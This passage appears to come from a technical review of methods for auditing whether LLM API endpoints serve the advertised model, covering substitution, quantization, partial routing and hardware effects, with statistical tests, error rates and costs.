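The sums run over all possible answers a. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For example, if one model calls heads 90% of the time and another 60%, the divergence is 0.09. The distance between two models is the average divergence over the prompts. This distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between the answers of two different models.

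To verify a model, the auditor accepts the endpoint if its distance from the reference stays below a chosen limit. The equal error rate is the rate of false alarms and of missed substitutes at the limit where the two are equally common. It falls as the auditor uses more prompts, here with 15 answers to each:

| Prompts used | Queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
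| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Even 240 queries cost no more than a few cents. But at an error rate of 7.3%, one failed check multiplies the odds of substitution by only about 13 (92.7 ÷ 7.3). If one endpoint in 20 serves a substitute model, an endpoint that fails a single check is still more likely to be serving the advertised model than a substitute.

Real audits are also likely to be harder than this test. Bruckner's honest comparisons used two halves of the same data, collected over the same period from the same mix of providers. An honest endpoint was closer to the reference than an impostor 97.1% of the time, but this fell to 88.0% when the reference came from a different provider. The impostor comparisons paired every model with every other, so most pairs were unrelated, but a seller who wants to save money may well choose a smaller model related to the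 named one.

The same distances give a rough idea of a model's family. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But further training can hide a model's origins. One Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama.

The method works only if the model answers without reasoning first. Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, such as OpenAI's o-series, because reasoning before answering is a different process and produces a different distribution of answers. Bruckner also excluded some flagship models that showed no reasoning but used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer. Some providers accepted the instruction to turn reasoning off but ignored it. An auditor of a current reasoning model therefore has to check the token count of each answer before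 trusting the fingerprint, and the method can't be used on some models.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Answers to factual questions can also identify a model if the facts are obscure enough. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, uses facts that a model only just knows or consistently gets wrong. A typical question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical. GPT-5.4's recorded answer is 126 °C.

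Questions about common facts don't help identify a model, because in tests with four reference models, other models matched the reference model's answers 78% to 96% of the time. For very obscure facts, the reference model's answers were guesses, and it repeated them only 39% to 45% of the time. For moderately obscure facts, it repeated its answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

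A shared wrong answer is stronger evidence that two responses came from the same model than a shared correct one. Different models can give the same correct boiling point, but there are many possible wrong values, and independently trained models are unlikely to give the same one. The auditor doesn't need to know the true value, since the test measures agreement with the reference model.

In the first stage, enrolment, the reference model proposes obscure items with numerical values in 15 areas, such as chromosome counts, drug half-lives and the release years of programming languages. The auditor turns each item into a question, asks the reference model several times, including at a higher temperature, and keeps the question only if the answers agree. The allowed difference depends on the subject. Boiling points may differ by 3 °C and half-lives by 10%, but chromosome counts must be identical.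 The auditor usually also discards questions that a small model answers in the same way.

Next comes calibration. The auditor asks the reference all the questions once more and counts how often it contradicts its recorded answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues had 224 questions and a self-disagreement rate of 1.3%, or 3 answers. The true rate could be higher, since 3 may have been a lucky result. They therefore use an upper bound p₀, the rate at which so few disagreements would occur only 1% of the time:

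P(X ≤ 3) = 0.01, where X ~ Binomial(224, p₀)

This gives p₀ ≈ 4.4%. In the audit, the suspect endpoint answers the same questions and the auditor counts the mismatches, k. The endpoint fails if the probability of k or more mismatches at an error rate of p₀ is less than 5%.

Suppose the suspect endpoint gives 12 mismatches in 224 answers, or 5.4%. That is four times as many as the reference gave, but an error rate of 4.4% would produce 12 or more about 29% of the time, so the endpoint passes. With 30 mismatches, or 13.4%, the probability of seeing that many or more is below one in ten million, so the endpoint fails. The cutoff is 16 mismatches.

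The test is deliberately lenient. An endpoint that does serve Sonnet, with a 1.3% error rate, will produce about 3 mismatches and almost never come near 16, so the real false-positive rate should be far below 5%. This leniency makes the test less likely to catch substitutes that closely match Sonnet. A substitute that disagrees with Sonnet on 10% of the questions would fail about 94% of the time, but one that disagrees on 5% would fail only about 10% of the time.

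In practice, most substitutes' answers differed much more than that. Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models from eight families against one another. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the named model or in the same price class, including 12 within a single family. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself.

The remaining 85 pairs put a more expensive model behind a cheaper name, and KBF missed 13 of them. A strong model has most of a weak model's knowledge, so it can reproduce many of the weak model's correct answers. Flagship models disagreed with the reference only 17% to 21% of the time on GPT-4.1-nano's questions, while GPT-4.1-nano disagreed 72% to 79% of the time on the flagships' questions. KBF is therefore better at showing that a weak model has replaced a strong one than the reverse. A seller has little reason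 to substitute a stronger model, but a router might.

An audit is cheap once the questions exist. Auditing Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the original 16 models, cost $0.24, and auditing GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67 in September 2026. In a separate run, enrolling six flagship models cost $7.07 in total. Fang and colleagues have since made question sets for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, and found no false alarms in 28 further self-tests. The detection results still come from the models of March 2026.

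Test questions become less reliable as models change. All 16 models still matched their recorded answers after seven weeks, but by September GLM-5's self-disagreement had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A new question set can also change the bound, p₀. Sonnet 4.6's September set had 436 questions and a self-disagreement rate of 6.4%, which puts p₀ at nearly 10%, more than twice the earlier bound. Passing an audit is therefore weaker evidence with some question sets than with others, so auditors should publish the bound along with the verdict.

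The binomial test also assumes that each answer is an independent trial. KBF sends up to ten questions in one request, so a single misreading by the model could make several answers wrong. The clean self-tests suggest this rarely matters, but 16 or even 44 tests are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of a few percent.

An auditor can generate new questions in private, so a relay cannot evade the test by blocking a published list. It could still learn to recognize the format of numbered fill-in-the-blank sentences. Fang and colleagues tried four other formats, including ordinary questions sent one at a time, on five models. Each format detected all ten substitutions with no false alarms.

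### Wrappers and false alarms

An honest relay may add its own system prompt, and a test that can't distinguish a different prompt from a different model will wrongly flag the relay. Fang and colleagues compared KBF with four other methods on five models under six wrappers. One wrapper had no role prompt, and the others cast the model in roles such as customer-support agent or medical assistant, at temperatures from 0 to 0.7. Two also added retrieved documents.

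The other methods were LLMmap, ZeroPrint, MET and IRIS. ZeroPrint measures how replies change when the auditor alters the question. MET compares the distributions of longer texts. IRIS, by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, uses random digits and strings.

| Method | False alarms (of 30) | Substitutions caught (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
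| MET | 29 | 60 |

MET's perfect detection means little, because it flagged honest and dishonest endpoints alike in almost every test. LLMmap and ZeroPrint partly share this problem, since they flagged honest endpoints nearly as often as dishonest ones.

KBF's developers ran this comparison under conditions that suited their method. They collected IRIS's reference answers at temperature 1 but tested it at lower temperatures, which changes the distribution that IRIS measures. MET needs a temperature above zero, but two of the wrappers set it to zero. An auditor who controls the temperature could avoid some of these errors, although a relay may ignore the requested setting.

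KBF can raise false alarms and miss quantization. In other tests, a system prompt that asked for approximate answers raised Kimi K2's mismatch rate to 20% and caused a false alarm. Across all 16 models and five further wrappers, KBF raised two false alarms in 80 tests, both for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose answers are often contradictory. KBF also flagged none of the nine endpoints in a test of quantized copies, so a clean result does not show that the weights have their original precision.

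### Which tool does the model choose?

Some services return only the name of the tool a model chooses, with no text to examine. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use that choice as a fingerprint. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and ask it to do the job without naming a tool. Models have stable preferences, probably because developers now train them specifically to use tools. The researchers randomize the order of the tools so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't distort the fingerprint.

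There are 20 such tasks, with 50 queries each. For each tool, the auditor squares the difference between the two endpoints' shares of choices, then adds up the squares. To find out how large this total gets by chance, a program pools the two endpoints' answers within each task, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the total, repeating this 1,000 times. The suspect fails if the real total is larger than 95% of the totals from the random splits.

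With these 1,000 queries per endpoint, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 small open-weight models and never reported a difference when comparing a model with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models. MET and RUT did just as well on the 630 pairs, though RUT needs token probabilities from the reference. The advantage of using tool choices is how they respond to wrappers.

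Wang and colleagues gave five models three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so any report of a changed model was a false alarm. In 15 tests, AgentProv raised one false alarm, an adapted version of LLMmap raised three, RUT eight and MET ten. The single space alone made MET reject three of the five models. A system prompt easily changes a model's wording but seldom changes which of two equivalent tools it calls more often.

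Wrappers badly affected MET in both comparisons. The results for LLMmap differed, with false alarms in 63% of one group's tests and 20% of the other's. The groups converted LLMmap into a verification test in different ways and used different models and prompts. In both comparisons the researchers' own method performed best, so a trial by a group with no method of its own would be better evidence than either.

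Imitating another model's tool choices is hard. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a description of GPT-4o's preferences and examples of its choices, and the test still rejected it. They also trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one on 48 tasks. The small model passed on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones, so auditors have good reason to keep some questions private.

### Long sequences, adapted questions and deliberate typos

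Most of these methods need a hundred or more queries, but *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can work from a single reply. It asks the model for 294 integers between 1 and 355, then identifies the model by which numbers it favours and how each number depends on those before it. In a test with 51 models, it was right 92.72% of the time from one reply and 97.12% from four.

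A long reply can apparently contain a lot of evidence, which fits poorly with Zhang, Zhang and Qin's conclusion that evidence builds up only across separate queries. Both findings may hold for the tasks and models each study tested, since these differ. But Meng and colleagues used the same three prompts, in English, Chinese and Japanese, for both training and test replies, and the true model was always one of the 51 models. Accuracy may be lower with an unfamiliar system prompt. A relay could also easily spot a request for 294 numbers.

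AdaptPrint, a method by Li and colleagues, tailors its test questions to the service. For example, it asks a medical assistant medical questions, so the test looks like ordinary use. A filter flagged 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions as off-topic, compared with 133 of LLMmap's 144.

The auditor first asks the suspect API and each candidate model the same question. Then the auditor gives each candidate the first part of the API's reply and checks which continuation is closest to the API's own. This step assumes that the model that wrote the reply will produce the closest continuation, even without the system prompt that shaped the original. Finally, the auditor asks the API and the candidates a follow-up question about the reply.

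Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models. Using three starting questions, AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.1% for ZeroPrint, 36.6% for LLMmap and 7.5% for MET. Much of the gap arose because the other methods' reference data came from one general system prompt. When those methods could use references from all the other system prompts, and every method chose among only 12 candidates, ZeroPrint's accuracy rose to 78.2% and AdaptPrint's to 87.0%. An auditor who knows roughly what wrapper a service uses can therefore gain almost as much from better references as from a better method.

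*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether one model was derived from another, for example by further training. It swaps neighbouring letters in a few words of a coding task and measures how the reply changes. If the same typos change two models' replies in similar ways, the models are probably related. SetPrint compares each change with that model's average change, so that a shift common to all the typos doesn't count as a similarity.

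At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method identified 40.3% of derived models, compared with 36.6% for the best earlier method of its kind. It is useful for tracing where a model came from, but it cannot verify that an endpoint serves the exact model named, because it is designed to match retrained and quantized copies too.

### Why token counts are not enough

Many APIs report how many tokens they counted in the input, which might help identify the model. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so two endpoints that use the same rules should report the same counts, apart from a fixed difference caused by hidden instructions. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Bo Chen (2026) tested whether these counts reveal a model's family. For each of 30 texts, Chen subtracted one endpoint's count from the other's, then calculated the share of texts that gave the most common difference.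 A score of 1 means that a fixed overhead explains every difference.

On 12 pairs of endpoints, the scores separated related from unrelated models perfectly. Chen set the threshold at 0.725 and applied it unchanged to 12 new pairs. Only six gave usable data, because some endpoints left out the counts and others limited or refused the requests. The test rejected both unrelated pairs but recognized only two of the four related ones. Two Qwen 3.8 models scored 0.54, and two versions of DeepSeek V4 scored 0.43.

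Matching token counts are good evidence that two endpoints process text the same way, but neither matching nor different counts show whether the models belong to the same family. A relay can also change the reported count. The counts are more useful for explaining another test's result, since unexpected extra tokens suggest a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues used them this way.

The study is small, but its design is worth copying. If Chen had stopped after the first 12 pairs, the method would have looked perfect. Few of the accuracy figures for the other methods come from tests that fixed the threshold in advance and used models chosen to be new to the method.

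### The turn that a test question covers

All these methods identify the model that answered the test questions. If the endpoint has a router or a safety fallback, a different model may answer the user.

An auditor who asks only for boiling points will miss a second model that answers only questions about viruses. But questions about drug half-lives might trigger a biology classifier, and the auditor could then mistake an announced fallback for substitution.

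Asking the test questions inside the student's conversation helps only a little. Fang and colleagues showed that KBF works inside coding agents, with their long system prompts, and that it raised no false alarms in four set-ups. But a test inside a conversation, like the question "which model are you?", identifies only the model that answers it. If the student switches back to Fable after a reply from Opus, the test will identify Fable. After a sticky fallback, it will identify Opus, even if Fable wrote the earlier replies.

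AdaptPrint is especially vulnerable to this problem because it compares several replies as if they came from one model. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the model stays the same during the test, since providers take longer than that to update it. This assumption is reasonable for updates, but a router can change the model between two messages.

The auditor could instead put the test question in the same message as the student's original question, so that the router has to choose one model for both. A request for 294 integers would work best because it needs only one reply. But the added text might change the router's choice, or a classifier might stop the first model after it has written the integers but before it discusses the virus. Even if neither happens, the test would identify only the model that answered the new message, not the one that answered the student earlier.

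## How can quantization and other small changes to a model be detected?

A quantized copy of a model usually chooses the same next token as the original but assigns different probabilities to the possible tokens. Guo and colleagues found a sizeable shift in these probabilities at only 1.7% of tokens in an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B. Factual questions, such as those about boiling points and half-lives, tend not to reveal such a change, so tests for small changes compare the probabilities instead.

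Suppose the original model gives token A a probability of 90% and token B 10%, and quantization reduces A's lead in the underlying scores by 0.1. The probabilities become 89.1% and 10.9%. An auditor who sees only the chosen tokens would need more than 6,000 draws to detect the change with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

Some APIs return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. B's value would move from −2.30 to −2.21, which a single reply could reveal if nothing else varied. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the same shift would not change the output unless A and B had been almost tied, in which case the answer could switch from one to the other.

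### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced MET, which needs only text. It measures how far apart the endpoint's and the reference's replies to the same prompts are, using the Maximum Mean Discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the reference, z and z′ are two replies from the endpoint, and E means the average over all pairs. The function k, called a string kernel, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the same model wrote both sets of replies, replies match about as often across the sets as within them, so the MMD is close to zero.

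For example, the reference might complete a sentence with "red mat", "red mat" and "red rug", and the endpoint with "old rug", "old rug" and "red rug". Two replies from the same set have the same word at 4/3 positions on average, and two from different sets at 2/3. The MMD is therefore 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

A permutation test, the reshuffling method that AgentProv also uses, checks whether chance could explain an MMD of 4/3. The six replies can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Four of those splits give an MMD of at least 4/3, so chance alone would produce such a result 20% of the time, and six replies are too few to support an accusation that the model was changed.

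In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts to continue a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. With ten 50-token replies per prompt from each of the two models being compared, MET had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-positive rate. That median covers several kinds of altered model, including 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit copies of a 32-bit original, and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider adds to make its text recognizable.

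Cai and colleagues used almost the same set-up but reported a power below 20% for smaller models, and usually close to 5%. They tested only 8-bit copies. Gao's separate results for each model explain much of the disagreement:

| Model | Power against a 4-bit copy | Power against an 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% |
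| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

MET flagged unaltered models 4% to 7% of the time, so its 6% detection rate for Gemma is no better than chance. Cai's finding holds for some small models but not for Llama 3 8B. An auditor therefore cannot give a single figure for a test's power to detect quantization.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. MET's power to detect the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B was 11% with English passages alone and 100% with French or Spanish ones. An auditor who tried only English could easily have missed the difference.

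These figures also apply only when the auditor can compare tokens. Most APIs return plain text, so the auditor has to compare characters instead, and this reduced the power for the same copy from 79% to 30%. Collecting fifty replies per prompt instead of ten raised the power to 96%, and Gao and colleagues estimate that an audit of that size would cost less than $5.

MET can also detect light retraining, even in text unrelated to the training data. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code for a single pass, MET detected the change in Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

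### Ranking replies against a local copy

An auditor who can run the genuine model locally can compute the probability that model gives each token in the endpoint's reply. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities in a test called RUT.

The auditor sends an ordinary user request to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. A program then scores each reply by how unlikely its tokens are under the local model. The most likely token at each position has rank 1, the next most likely has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks. A four-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 4 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0)/4 = 0.35.

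Next, the program finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores. If it is higher than 60 of them, its position r is 0.6, and ties are broken at random. Over many requests, an honest endpoint's positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cheaper model may choose unlikely tokens more often, which pushes the positions towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

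ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where n is the number of requests and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position. With four requests, perfectly even positions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.02, while 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38. A real audit uses 100 requests and flags the endpoint if an honest one would produce such a large value less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues compared RUT with MET, allowing each 100 calls to the endpoint. They varied the share of replies that came from the quantized copy from 0% to 100% and averaged the power over that range, so the power against a full replacement is higher than these figures:

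| Model | 4-bit copy, RUT | 4-bit copy, MET | 8-bit copy, RUT | 8-bit copy, MET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |

A test that ignored the replies and reported a change at random 5% of the time would score 5%. RUT therefore improves on MET for 4-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, but neither test is useful for the 8-bit copies at this budget.

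RUT was much better at detecting changes that directly affect safety. When a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safeguards, RUT's average power was 86% to 90%. It also detected training on 500 harmful question-and-answer examples within the first pass through them. However, this sensitivity also led to false alarms over harmless system prompts in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

RUT's requests look like normal traffic, so a dishonest relay can't easily single them out. But the auditor needs the model's weights and the hardware to run them, so RUT can't be used on closed models such as Claude.

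### Tracking log probabilities

For a closed model, an auditor can at least compare the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses only the letter "x" as the prompt. The auditor requests one token of output and records the log probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20.

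Even an unchanged endpoint returns slightly different values each time, so the auditor averages several replies. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier replies and bᵢ is its average in the later ones, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens seen. A permutation test again shows how large S gets by chance.

The researchers tested this on 290 versions of five small open-weight models, altered by retraining them for between 1 and 512 steps, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. The method could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while MET could do so only when half the weights were removed. The method could also detect a single step of ordinary retraining on one example.

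All the methods were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for MET. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. A provider can also block such cheap queries by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

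None of the 290 versions was a quantized copy. Quantization changes nearly all the weights, so the method should be able to detect it, but this experiment doesn't show how often it would.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

The near-tie between tokens A and B offers a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. If A's score exceeds B's by g, the probability of A at temperature T is

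P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, with equal scores, each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. If a change to the model gives A a lead of 0.01, the probability of A rises to 50.2% at temperature 1 but to 99.995% at temperature 0.001. Sampling at a very low temperature can therefore reveal a change too small to see in ordinary replies.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls prompts with such ties "border inputs" and introduces a test based on them, B3IT. The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding inside the computer creates some exact ties, which would otherwise be almost impossible, and small variations from run to run decide which token is chosen.

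The auditor then sends five border inputs 50 times each to record how often each answer appears, and later repeats each input three times. If two answers to an input are still equally likely and the draws are independent, all three repeats will agree a quarter of the time, so agreement on one input is weak evidence of a change. Agreement on all five inputs would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

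B3IT scored 0.9 on an extended version of the same benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. MET, also run at temperature 0, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of retraining.

The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They left out the more expensive endpoints, so the figure may not hold for flagship models. Like Bruckner's one-word prompts, the method fails on models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off.

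B3IT and log-probability tracking usually compare an endpoint's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so neither would detect a relay that had sold a quantized copy from the start.

### When hardware or software changes the reply

A sensitive test can also detect changes unrelated to the weights, such as a switch to a different graphics chip or inference engine (the program that runs the model on the chip). Different chips and engines order their calculations differently, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total because computers round after each step.

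Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, describe a matrix calculation whose exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 chip returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

A language model performs billions of such operations, and the differences can grow. The same 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B was asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on one combination of chip and software, 50% on another and 56% on a third. On this question, changing the chip and software moved the probability far more than the one percentage point in the invented quantization example.

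These differences are regular enough to identify the system that ran a model. Wimbauer and colleagues ran three small models on 30 systems, which combined four inference engines, three chips and six programs for calculating attention, a central step in these models. They asked the models yes-or-no questions and had them recall rare strings, find numbers in long texts and repeat sentences 100 times. A classifier learned which answers came from which system.

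At temperature 0 it identified the engine, the attention program and the chip every time. Above that, random sampling hid some of the signal, even with 50 replies per prompt:

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention program | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| Chip | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

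To use the classifier, an auditor must know the model and its system prompt and have examples from the candidate systems. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may run equipment and software that no outsider can reproduce. The experiment used only models with 16-bit precision, so it doesn't show whether a classifier could tell a quantized model from the original running on a different chip.

Even one machine can give varying results. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the calculations. An auditor's result may therefore depend on how busy the service was.

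Comparing replies for an exact match doesn't work in practice. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services at temperature 0, and no reply from Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2 9B exactly matched the one from their own copy. Less sensitive tests are less affected by a change of chip. When Zhu and colleagues moved three genuine models to another chip, RUT wrongly flagged them 6% to 9% of the time and MET 8% to 14%, while the target false-alarm rate was 5%. But these tests also miss many 8-bit copies, so an auditor has to accept more missed copies in exchange for fewer false alarms.

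Some false alarms have even simpler causes. One service left out the space at the start of each reply from Mistral 7B. MET compares characters position by position, so the missing space shifted every later character, and MET flagged the service every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MET flagged it in 21% of tests. Temperature can also cause false alarms. MET almost always reports a difference between temperatures of 0.5 and 1, so a relay that ignores the requested temperature will look as if it has replaced the model.

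### Can a test identify the cause?

Two recent methods compare deployments of a model, but neither is known to distinguish quantization from a change of hardware. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, sent 12 fixed prompts 50 times each to seven services offering a DeepSeek model, then compared how often each one-token answer appeared with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's service matched its own probabilities, and the other six services differed from them.

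Wu and colleagues state that the test cannot identify which component changed or the level of quantization. Their results also show that a large difference is a poor guide to precision, since the only service whose label mentioned 8-bit weights was the closest of the six to the official one.

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) uses pseudo-random sequences to recognize controlled variations of a model. According to Wu and colleagues, it needs 40 queries to record a configuration and eight to recognize it later. An auditor could try to separate the effects of quantization from those of the chip by recording the original model and an 8-bit copy on each of several chips. If the endpoint matched the 8-bit copy regardless of the chip, quantization would be the likelier explanation. A match with a known configuration still wouldn't rule out an unknown one that behaves the same way.

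The provider often knows the cause but may not reveal it. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes in 189 commercial endpoints over more than four months in 2025. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. B3IT flagged eight of 53 endpoints over 23 days. One was explained by a public changelog, which showed that Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion.

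A change with an innocent cause can still matter to users. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's replies worse for weeks in 2025. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. An evaluator who tested Claude then would have had reason to discard some results, even though nobody had substituted another model.

### Effects on ability and safety

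Quantization's measured effects on ability range from negligible to severe. Cai and colleagues compared five models with their 8-bit copies on four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed the same or fell by less than half a percentage point. The largest fall on any benchmark was for Llama 3 8B, from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems. The size of that drop is uncertain because the 8-bit copy's score didn't vary over four runs, which is odd at a temperature of 0.5.

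Gao and colleagues found a much larger effect in two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, whose 4-bit copies solved none of 20 programming problems. The original Llama 3.1 8B got 67% right, while its 4-bit copy wrote nonsense. This looks more like a faulty conversion than the usual effect of 4-bit weights, and it may help explain why MET detected that copy every time.

Short tests may miss damage that builds up over a long task. Wu and colleagues found little connection between how much a service differed from the official one and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But the service with the largest occasional deviations passed 83% of the coding tasks that required the least work from the model and only 14% of those that required the most. This is weak evidence that the deviations caused the failures, because long tasks are usually harder and the gap between this service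 and the comparison services didn't grow steadily with task length.

None of these studies measured whether quantization changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. Cai and colleagues warn that quantization might affect safety, but their benchmarks test only ability. A stable MMLU score is little reassurance, because a model can retain its knowledge and still change which requests it refuses.

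If a model is almost equally likely to refuse or answer a request, the small shift caused by quantization could change which it does at temperature 0. If ten requests changed from refusal to answer and ten changed the other way, the overall refusal rate would stay the same, so an evaluator should compare the two versions request by request as well as comparing their overall rates.

With an open-weight model, an evaluator can run the same safety test on the original and the quantized copy. The evaluator needs about 430 independent requests per version to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. With a closed model, the developer would have to run the comparison or give the evaluator access to both versions.

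## How can one detect that only some requests go to another model?

A service that sends every request to the wrong model is fairly easy to catch. One that sends every tenth request there still returns genuine replies nine times out of ten. The auditor sees the same kind of mixture as before, here written with π for the routing fraction that Zhang and colleagues call ε:

Q = (1 − π)P_named + πP_other

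When a fraction π of requests goes to another model, the endpoint gives a certain answer with probability a + π(b − a), where a is the probability that the named model gives that answer and b is the probability that the other model does. The auditor therefore has to detect a difference that is only π times the difference between the models.

It doesn't take many requests to reach the other model at least once. If 5% of requests go to it, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 59 requests, the chance is 95%. It is harder to tell which replies came from the other model, because nothing marks them.

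### How the number of queries grows

In the earlier example, the named model gives an odd answer to the probe 5% of the time and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. To detect a routing fraction of 10% with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate, an auditor needs about 350 queries, and a fraction of 5% takes about 1,200. Halving the fraction roughly quadruples the number of queries because the difference in the rate of odd answers halves while the noise stays much the same.

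If the named model never gave the odd answer, a single one would be enough to flag the service. This would take about 60 queries if 10% of requests went to another model and 120 if 5% did. The number of queries needed then grows with 1/π rather than 1/π². But the auditor has to establish that odd answers really are that rare. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if none appears in 10,000 replies from the reference, a test that flags the service at the first odd answer can use at most 166 queries before its false-positive rate might exceed 5%.

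MET, the test that compares two sets of replies, loses power quickly for the same reason. The quantity it calculates is, strictly speaking, the square of the MMD, and it shrinks with the square of the routing fraction:

MMD²(P_named, Q) = π² × MMD²(P_named, P_other)

At π = 20%, only 4% of the original value remains. Cai and colleagues measured the effect by mixing replies from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with replies from their 8-bit copies. They raised the share of 8-bit replies in steps of 20 percentage points and ran MET 100 times at each step. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same rate at which it flags an honest endpoint.

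The letter p has two meanings in their paper. In the formula for the mixture, it is the share of requests that reach the named model, so π = 1 − p. In the experiment, it is the share of 8-bit replies, so π = p. MET fails at 20% substitution, but applying the formula's meaning of p to the results would wrongly give 80%.

Even when only 20% of requests go to another model, the switch is detectable in principle. By the formula above, roughly 25 times as many replies should restore the original power, though few auditors would pay for that many. An 8-bit copy is also much harder to detect than a different model.

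### Estimating the fraction from random strings

In IRIS, a method by Zhang and colleagues, the auditor asks for random numbers and strings, such as 16 binary digits or eight decimal digits. The auditor first collects replies from the reference endpoint and from likely substitutes. A program then computes 179 numbers for each reply, including measures of how often each digit appears, which digit tends to follow which, and the length of runs of the same digit. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that the named model wrote a given reply.

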